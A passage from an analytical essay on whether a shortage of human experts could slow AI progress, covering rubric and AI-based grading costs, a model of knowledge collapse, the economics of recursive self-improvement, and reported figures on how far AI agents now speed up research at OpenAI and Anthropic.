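But knowledge that experts can't explain may still show in what they do. A radiologist may not be able to say why a scan worries her, yet a model can learn from her assessments of 10,000 scans. Developers who buy complete records of office work are paying for this kind of evidence. The lack of tacit knowledge in text is therefore mainly a reason to record experts while they are still working. These recordings would slowly go out of date, and someone would have to develop new judgement when a new disease or law appeared.

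Experts have traditionally passed on such judgement to the novices who work for them. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) uses a theoretical model to show that firms can reduce long-term growth when they automate the novices' tasks.

### What could replace human graders

Rubrics let a few experts do the work of many. If a lawyer spends five hours writing a rubric and a model uses it to grade 10,000 answers, each answer takes less than two seconds of her time. Grading them all herself at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. However, any mistake in the rubric affects all 10,000 grades. If it gives a point for every risk that an answer mentions, the model being trained may learn to list 50 trivial risks, which makes the one that matters hard to find. Experts therefore have to keep reading samples and revising the rubric. With rubrics, developers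 need fewer experts but depend more on each one's judgement.

With AI feedback, a model compares answers on its own, often by following written principles. This is cheap. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), generating and labelling a pair of answers cost one to two cents. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, people's labels cost about eight cents each, while GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. The people in that study were not specialists, who can cost far more. A lawyer who charges $400 an hour and needs 15 minutes for an answer costs $100 for that answer.

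Checking whether the cheap labels are good enough is harder. *Human or Synthetic?* used a third model to judge the models it had trained, so its results can't show whether experts would have agreed. Asking more models may not help, because they may make the same mistakes. If five experts each err independently on 20% of cases, their majority verdict is wrong on about 6%, whereas five copies of a model that all err on the same 20% of cases are still wrong on 20%.

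Simulated environments avoid some of this grading. A developer might build a copy of a company's accounting software, ask a model to process an invoice, and have a program check whether the right amount reached the right account. 茄子 reports that some researchers expect such environments to partly replace human feedback, and that in July Mercor bought a company that designs them. Experts still have to decide what the simulation should contain and what counts as success, but models can then practise in it millions of times. This method suits bookkeeping much better than negotiation, where the simulated people would have to react as real ones do.

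Finally, developers can use results that took years to arrive. Hospitals hold records of old diagnoses and of what happened next, so a model could learn in 2026 from decisions made in 2016. The records show only what followed the treatment each patient received, so they provide little evidence about other treatments the model might recommend. Old outcomes are also less useful in fields that change quickly, such as tax planning, where ten-year-old evidence may be worthless even though evidence of the same age about tumours is still valid.

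All of these methods reduce the expert time needed for a given amount of training, yet developers are buying more expert time. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), claims that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He sells that knowledge, and developers may be buying more of it because they are extending their models to more professions. Still, they would hardly pay lawyers' rates if a model's verdict, available for a cent, were equally useful, so the substitutes for expert time were evidently not good enough in late 2026.

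### A model of knowledge collapse

The fullest mathematical account of how AI could erode expertise is *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026). In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms.

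When people solve their own problems, they usually also learn something that could help others. A programmer who tracks down a rare fault, for example, repairs her own system and learns something other programmers could use. She gets nearly all of the benefit from the repair but almost none from what others learn, so she has little reason to consider the benefit to them. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. If AI repairs the fault for her, she loses little, but nobody adds to the knowledge that others could use.

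In the model, general knowledge X is the precision of a community's shared estimate of a changing world (precision is one divided by the variance). In slightly simplified notation, the stock in the next period follows from

1/X_next = 1/(X + c × n × e) + v

Here e is the effort each person puts into learning, n is the number of people who share what they learn, c is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock, and v is how much the world changes between periods. Suppose v is 0.1 and people's efforts add 5 to the stock each period. A stock of 5 then maintains itself, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2, which corresponds to a precision of 1/0.2 = 5. If people permanently contributed half as much, the stock would fall and settle at about 3.9 rather than collapse.

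A collapse requires a feedback from knowledge to effort. People choose their effort so that

e^(α−1) = k × G(X) × g(Y)

G(X) is the chance that the shared estimate is accurate enough to be useful. Y is how precisely a person knows her own case, from both her own effort and AI, and g(Y) is how much a little more precision would improve her chance of getting the case right. The constant k reflects how productive her effort is, and α sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. Better AI raises Y, which lowers g(Y) and makes her own effort less worthwhile. As people contribute less, X falls, and learning about one's own case becomes worth even less because there is less general knowledge to combine it with.

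Whether this spiral ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α−1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when its return falls by 1%. The critical value is 4. When X is close to zero, a tenfold drop in X reduces the effort needed to maintain it by a factor of 100. It also reduces G(X), and with it the return to effort, by a factor of about 3.2. If the elasticity is above 4, this lower return cuts people's effort by more than a factor of 100 and knowledge drains away, whereas below 4 knowledge recovers.

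| Elasticity of effort | Effort left if its return halves | Fall in effort when a small X drops tenfold | What happens to a small stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.2-fold | Recovers |
| 2 | 25% | 10-fold | Recovers |
| 4 | 6% | 100-fold | Borderline |
| 6 | 1.6% | 1,000-fold | Drains away |

If the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it only if AI's advice stays below a certain accuracy. If the advice is more accurate than that, general knowledge vanishes from any starting level. If the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge does not vanish in this way, but more accurate advice still reduces it and, past some point, leaves people worse off.

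An elasticity of 4 is very high. If people's effort became half as rewarding, they would cut it by about 94%. It is hard to imagine doctors cutting back that much, because they have to complete years of training whatever software they use. It is easier to imagine with people who answer strangers' questions on a website for free. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for any real group.

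#### Objections to the model

The lack of this estimate is the most important of five objections that Kallel and El Louadi (2026) raise in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique from July. They expect the elasticity to differ widely between professions, because licences, liability and professional pride keep some people learning. They propose measuring it as companies introduce AI to different teams at different times, by tracking how much each team still contributes to shared knowledge. This would be difficult, because a team that seems to contribute less may only have moved its discussions to private channels.

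They also object that the model treats AI as unable to produce general knowledge, and cite AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures as a counterexample. This is only partly fair, because Acemoglu and colleagues include a version in which AI adds a fixed amount to the stock of general knowledge every period, so it never falls to zero. In the numerical example, if AI added 1 per period and people added nothing, the stock would settle at about 2.7, just over half of its original level. But that version assumes AI's contribution doesn't grow as AI improves, which seems too pessimistic after the mathematical results of 2026, at least for fields where a program can check new findings.

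The other objections are weaker. Kallel and El Louadi note that earlier fears that writing, printing and calculators would weaken the mind proved exaggerated, but they concede that AI differs because it can do the reasoning itself. They add that the model leaves out new kinds of skill that combine people and machines.

Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the original paper, describes one remedy, a temporary ban on AI agents' tailored advice followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi's last objection is that no company wants to make its own product worse. They favour the original paper's other remedy, better ways for people to pool what they learn.

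Robbins points out in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is alike and makes choices for a single period. Real communities have senior people whose role is to teach and maintain standards. Their contribution, like AI's fixed contribution, would prevent a fall to zero. But senior experts start as juniors, so if too few juniors learn the profession, that protection lasts for about one working lifetime.

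#### What the model implies for AI progress

Even if every assumption held, the model would not show that AI stalls. It holds the accuracy of AI's advice constant while general knowledge disappears. People make worse decisions because they can no longer use good advice. Kallel and El Louadi describe AI's advice as getting worse too, since AI draws on the same knowledge, but that is an additional assumption. It is plausible for subjects where AI learns mostly from recent human work, and much less plausible where AI can generate and check its own work.

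*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents a model closer to the problem of finding evaluators, in which the shared resource is society's ability to check what AI produces. Someone who lets AI think for her considers the loss of her own skill, but not that one fewer person can now catch errors or train beginners. Competition makes this worse, because anyone who uses less AI than her rivals risks falling behind.

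### How soon a shortage would arrive

A fall in recruitment reduces the number of experts very slowly. Suppose a profession has taken in the same number of people each year for decades, everyone stays for 35 years, and recruitment then drops permanently by 20%. After five years, five of the 35 yearly intakes are a fifth smaller, so the profession has shrunk by 20% × 5/35, or about 3%. The last column counts only people with at least ten years of experience, who are the most likely to do the hardest grading.

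| Years since recruitment fell | Fewer people in the profession | Fewer people with ten years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 6% | 0% |
| 20 | 11% | 8% |
| 35 | 20% | 20% |

AI has been changing much faster than the profession. A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in five years. That extrapolation is unreliable, but even at one doubling every 16 months, the horizon would grow 13-fold before the profession had lost 3% of its members. A shortage of recruits is therefore very unlikely to stall AI progress before the late 2030s, and could do so later only if models still needed people to judge their work.

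Experts who are still working could become less useful much sooner. If each lost 5% of their skill within a year, the profession would lose more capacity than it would from five years of reduced recruitment. Polish doctors' detection rates fell by about a fifth within months, although AI may not have caused the fall. People who supervise AI may also stop judging its output properly. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research in several professions, warns that researchers and teachers who face too many AI suggestions may begin to approve them without really evaluating them.

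This could already happen in the grading of AI. One contractor told Bianet that her client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. A grader under that pressure has a strong incentive to let a chatbot write the assessment. The developer would then pay for an expert's judgement and receive another model's, even with no shortage of experts. Unlike a missing generation of experts, this problem can be corrected fairly quickly if the developer allows more time and regularly tests its graders on cases where it already knows the right answer.

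## Whether AI can take over AI research

A shortage of human experts would matter much less for AI progress if AI systems could do the research. A person needs about 20 years of education and several more of practice to become a good researcher, but a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips can support. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, thinks that fewer than a hundred top researchers may drive the biggest innovations in AI. If a model were as good as those researchers, developers could run thousands or even millions of copies of it.

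If AI can do only part of the research, the part left to people limits how fast the whole can go. Suppose agents take over half of a team's work and do it ten times as fast. The team then works only about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half still takes just as long. Even infinitely fast agents could only double the team's speed.

### How research effort becomes progress

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that relates what researchers put in to what they get out. A common version for algorithmic efficiency A is

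growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

R is research effort, including people, AI agents and compute for experiments. λ sets how much progress speeds up when effort increases, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, for example, doubling the effort makes efficiency grow 41% faster at first. But once efficiency has doubled, the same effort produces half the growth rate. To keep the growth rate constant, effort has to quadruple each time efficiency doubles.

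Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this effect in several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). The number of components on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s to 2014, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers. Research effort therefore doubled about four times while chip density doubled about 21 times, so β was about a fifth of λ. For the US economy as a whole, their figures imply that β was about three times λ.

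Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but far more slowly in chip design. AI research has no comparably long record, and nobody knows which case it resembles more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up even when each improvement takes more work, as long as the amount of work people can do grows fast enough.

### When AI-made improvements sustain themselves

If AI does the research, better methods also increase the research effort. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and AI does all of its research. When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement. R grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

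growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

With no new chips or people, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if λ is larger than β, and more time if λ is smaller.

In practice, a 1% gain in efficiency may raise research effort by more or less than 1%. If it raises effort by ε percent, the feedback loop has strength ε × λ/β, and improvements sustain themselves when this exceeds 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, uses the same kind of test in more detailed models. It multiplies the elasticities around each loop, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%.

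The table shows one case on each side of the threshold and a third in which a constant number of people do the research without AI. In all three, the first doubling takes eight months, close to the recent pace.

| Doubling of efficiency | No feedback (β = 1) | Strength 0.5 (λ = 0.5, β = 1) | Strength 2 (λ = 0.5, β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Second | 16 | 11 | 6.7 |
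| Third | 32 | 16 | 5.7 |
| Fourth | 64 | 23 | 4.8 |
| Fifth | 128 | 32 | 4.0 |
| All five | 21 years | 7.5 years | 2.4 years |

With a strength of 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about four years. That is impossible, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process, such as a limit on how efficient any method can be. With a strength of 0.5, AI research slows down on a fixed stock of chips, but it still completes five doublings almost three times as fast as it would without feedback.

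Much of the dispute over recursive self-improvement comes from people using the term for different things. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development without any human involvement. Recursive self-improvement has already begun by the loosest definition, but the loop in the middle column would never make growth faster than exponential.

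### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce chips

The table assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even when the number of chips stays the same. But researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a thousand new AI researchers have to wait for the same experiments, they may add very little.

Economists describe this with a formula for research effort that separates the two inputs:

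R = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour by people and AI, and a is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), describes how well one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress however much there is of the other. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).)

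The next table gives both inputs equal weight and keeps compute fixed. Its last column describes a severe shortage of researchers, with no AI to replace them.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a tenth of the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.18 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 0.32 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 0.43 times |

A low elasticity makes runaway progress much less likely, because even 100 times the labour only doubles research effort. But it also makes a shortage of researchers more harmful. AI could therefore be very useful in preventing a stall even if limited compute kept it from causing runaway progress, since it would only have to replace the missing researchers.

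Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as the relative price of the two changed between 2014 and 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes when they counted all research compute alike, but complements (σ below 1) when they allowed for the growing size of the leading models, which makes realistic experiments more expensive.

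The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. AI researchers could save compute by finding errors before a run starts, choosing experiments better and stopping hopeless ones early. But some methods show their value only at large scale, as the transformer partly did, and large runs use a lot of compute however well they are planned. Data from four companies over ten years are too limited to settle the question.

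OpenAI says it asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If a team with 60% of its staff and the agents does as much as a full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The questions were hypothetical, and researchers may not know how losing 30% of their compute would affect their work. Still, the answers suggest that agents already replace a good deal of human labour at OpenAI, and that its researchers value a given share of their compute slightly more than the same share of their colleagues.

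AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October 2026, or $600,000 over 250 working days. For the tenth of researchers who used agents most, the cost was at least $23,000 a day each. OpenAI pays less than list price, but it can't run experiments on the chips its agents are using. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects compute to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks disappear.

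### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's November study is the most detailed public record of how much AI research agents can do. By October 2026, the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled to 46%, but the rate varies widely by type of work. Two of the rates below come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the study.

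| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

These differences matter because a researcher has to check an agent's work and redo what it got wrong. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless. On average, an agent with a 79% success rate would save 62% of the researcher's time, while one with a 25% success rate would save only 8%. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

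Agents are weak at building training environments, which reinforcement learning needs in large numbers. If agents don't improve at this, such tasks will make up a growing share of the work left for people. OpenAI acknowledges that the overall rise in success may partly reflect which tasks the researchers chose to hand over.

Who comes up with the ideas matters even more than who writes the code. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well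 only after Codex suggested a change.

The researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas in both models. They are judging their own contribution, so they may underrate the AI's. But the change in pretraining between two models released only a few months apart is notable because a better pretraining method helps every later stage. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. Others complained that the agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing.

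Using far more agents has not yet made OpenAI's models improve dramatically faster. Between May and October, the agents' daily working time rose elevenfold, from about 4 hours per researcher to about 46. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024.

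Most of the increase came too late to affect many of the models in the index, because developers need months to turn a new method into a finished model. The comparison is biased against the agents in this respect. If they are as useful as OpenAI's researchers think, the index should rise noticeably faster in 2027. If it doesn't, the extra agents will have done a lot of work without advancing AI much.

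### How much AI has sped up Anthropic

Anthropic estimated in its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

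The index is easy to overinterpret. If the 26% took people no time and they did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The first tasks Claude takes over may also be the easiest, in which case the trend will slow before it reaches 100%.

METR found that Anthropic's pace, measured by results, has roughly doubled. Its staff had access to internal data for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three models that Anthropic had completed between July and October but had not released.

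Whether AI caused the doubling is harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, could not have sustained it for so long. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, AI alone made Anthropic's models improve about 1.8 times as fast.

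Anthropic's acceleration may have other causes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that much of it came from catching up with the leading developers, which is easier than moving ahead of them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in training compute. Anthropic could still have had more staff and more compute for experiments. OpenAI's figures improved more slowly, which is another reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace of the whole industry.

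METR may have good answers to these objections in the evidence Anthropic redacted. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR's staff disagreed on some points. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded on 5 November that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and noted that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

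A doubling would also matter under Anthropic's rules, because the company has promised stronger security and monitoring once AI lets it make two years' progress in one. In August it said its models had not reached that point. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks they now have, based on her colleagues' report. McCandlish left the question open and promised a further report from the company.

#### Why staff surveys and code counts are not enough

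Anthropic's employees report a much bigger effect than METR does. Those who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with a doubled pace, unless most of the extra work does little to improve models or people greatly overestimate their gains.

People may overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, but people's impressions of their own speed may be no more accurate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

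Counting code avoids this problem, but coding is only part of a researcher's work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output. For example, if coding accounts for a third of the value of a researcher's work and the rest stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output (8^(1/3) = 2).

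The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI agents can write long programs where a short one would do, and when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for programs they would not have bothered to write. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### When outsiders test the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

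Two cases are a small sample, and researchers may be hard to please when someone else answers their own question. But the failure is consistent with what OpenAI's staff say about research taste. METR's researchers likewise rejected every evaluation that newer models designed. In each case, the agents could do the technical work but fell short on the part that no program could check.

AI agents are not yet reliably more cost-effective than people, even on tasks where a program can measure the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

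METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. AI did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. METR calls the budget at which they do equally well the "expenditure horizon", and it was at most $3,300.

The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, and it would be too low if it included easier, earlier improvements. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable but many were not very original. Even so, the difference between models only about a year apart is large. A few more improvements of that size would make agents cheaper than humans for this kind of work, which a program can score.

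### How strong the feedback is

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the earlier formula, its current strength would be 0.1 to 0.2. He expects progress to remain very fast compared with other technologies, and he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

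Cunningham and colleagues also conclude from a rough calculation that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but appears to be getting stronger. It should strengthen as AI takes on more of the work. Making agents 1% better adds only about 0.1% to the total research effort when they supply a tenth of it, but about 0.5% when they supply half. Whether the feedback can become self-sustaining then depends on λ/β. If that ratio is 2, AI has to supply only half of the effort, but if it is 0.5, even complete automation is not enough.

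Nobody has measured the ratio well for today's models. Cunningham and Whitfill describe their estimates as very loose, and the effect of better models on the search for better methods is the most uncertain. An acceleration could stall for lack of data, compute or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. AI could also become much better at AI research benchmarks without becoming much better at other valuable work.

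A loop below the threshold can still prevent a stall. Suppose more compute alone would raise efficiency by 10%. With a strength of 0.5, that gain leads to another 5%, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on, for a total of about 20%. In general, a strength of s multiplies the long-run growth rate by 1/(1 − s).

The next table applies this to a severe slowdown in which physical compute grows 1.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and efficiency gains slow in proportion. At recent rates, a 3,375-fold gain in effective compute takes three years.

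| Strength of the feedback | Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for a 3,375-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.32-fold | 1.98-fold | 11.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.41-fold | 2.12-fold | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.74-fold | 2.61-fold | 8.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.03-fold | 4.54-fold | 5.4 |

If Naam is right, AI would shorten the wait by about a year at most, and a shortage of chips would still cause a stall. If the feedback had a strength of 0.75, AI would restore the recent threefold growth in efficiency, but the feedback would still be too weak to sustain itself.

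An estimate based on METR's figures falls in between. If AI alone has made Anthropic's models improve 1.8 times as fast, and that pace lasts, the strength of the feedback is about 0.44. But a company that has just started to use agents heavily may get a one-time boost, which would make the feedback look stronger than it is. The figure also covers only well-specified tasks, where AI helps most.

Pachocki thinks a different kind of breakthrough, a wave of pretraining advances, is possible as soon as 2027. He thinks the usual focus on fully automated research overlooks what AI could do for pretraining alone, and says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's latest models.

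AI could produce such a wave without a self-sustaining loop, by finding many overlooked improvements within a few months and then running out. A 27-fold gain in efficiency would still equal three years of progress at the recent rate. But having to test each improvement at full scale would limit how quickly the gains arrived.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but even if OpenAI were five years late, a fall in recruitment in the 2020s would not yet have greatly reduced the number of experienced researchers. AI agents would have to learn to choose good research questions by then, and so far they have improved much faster at investigating questions that people give them.
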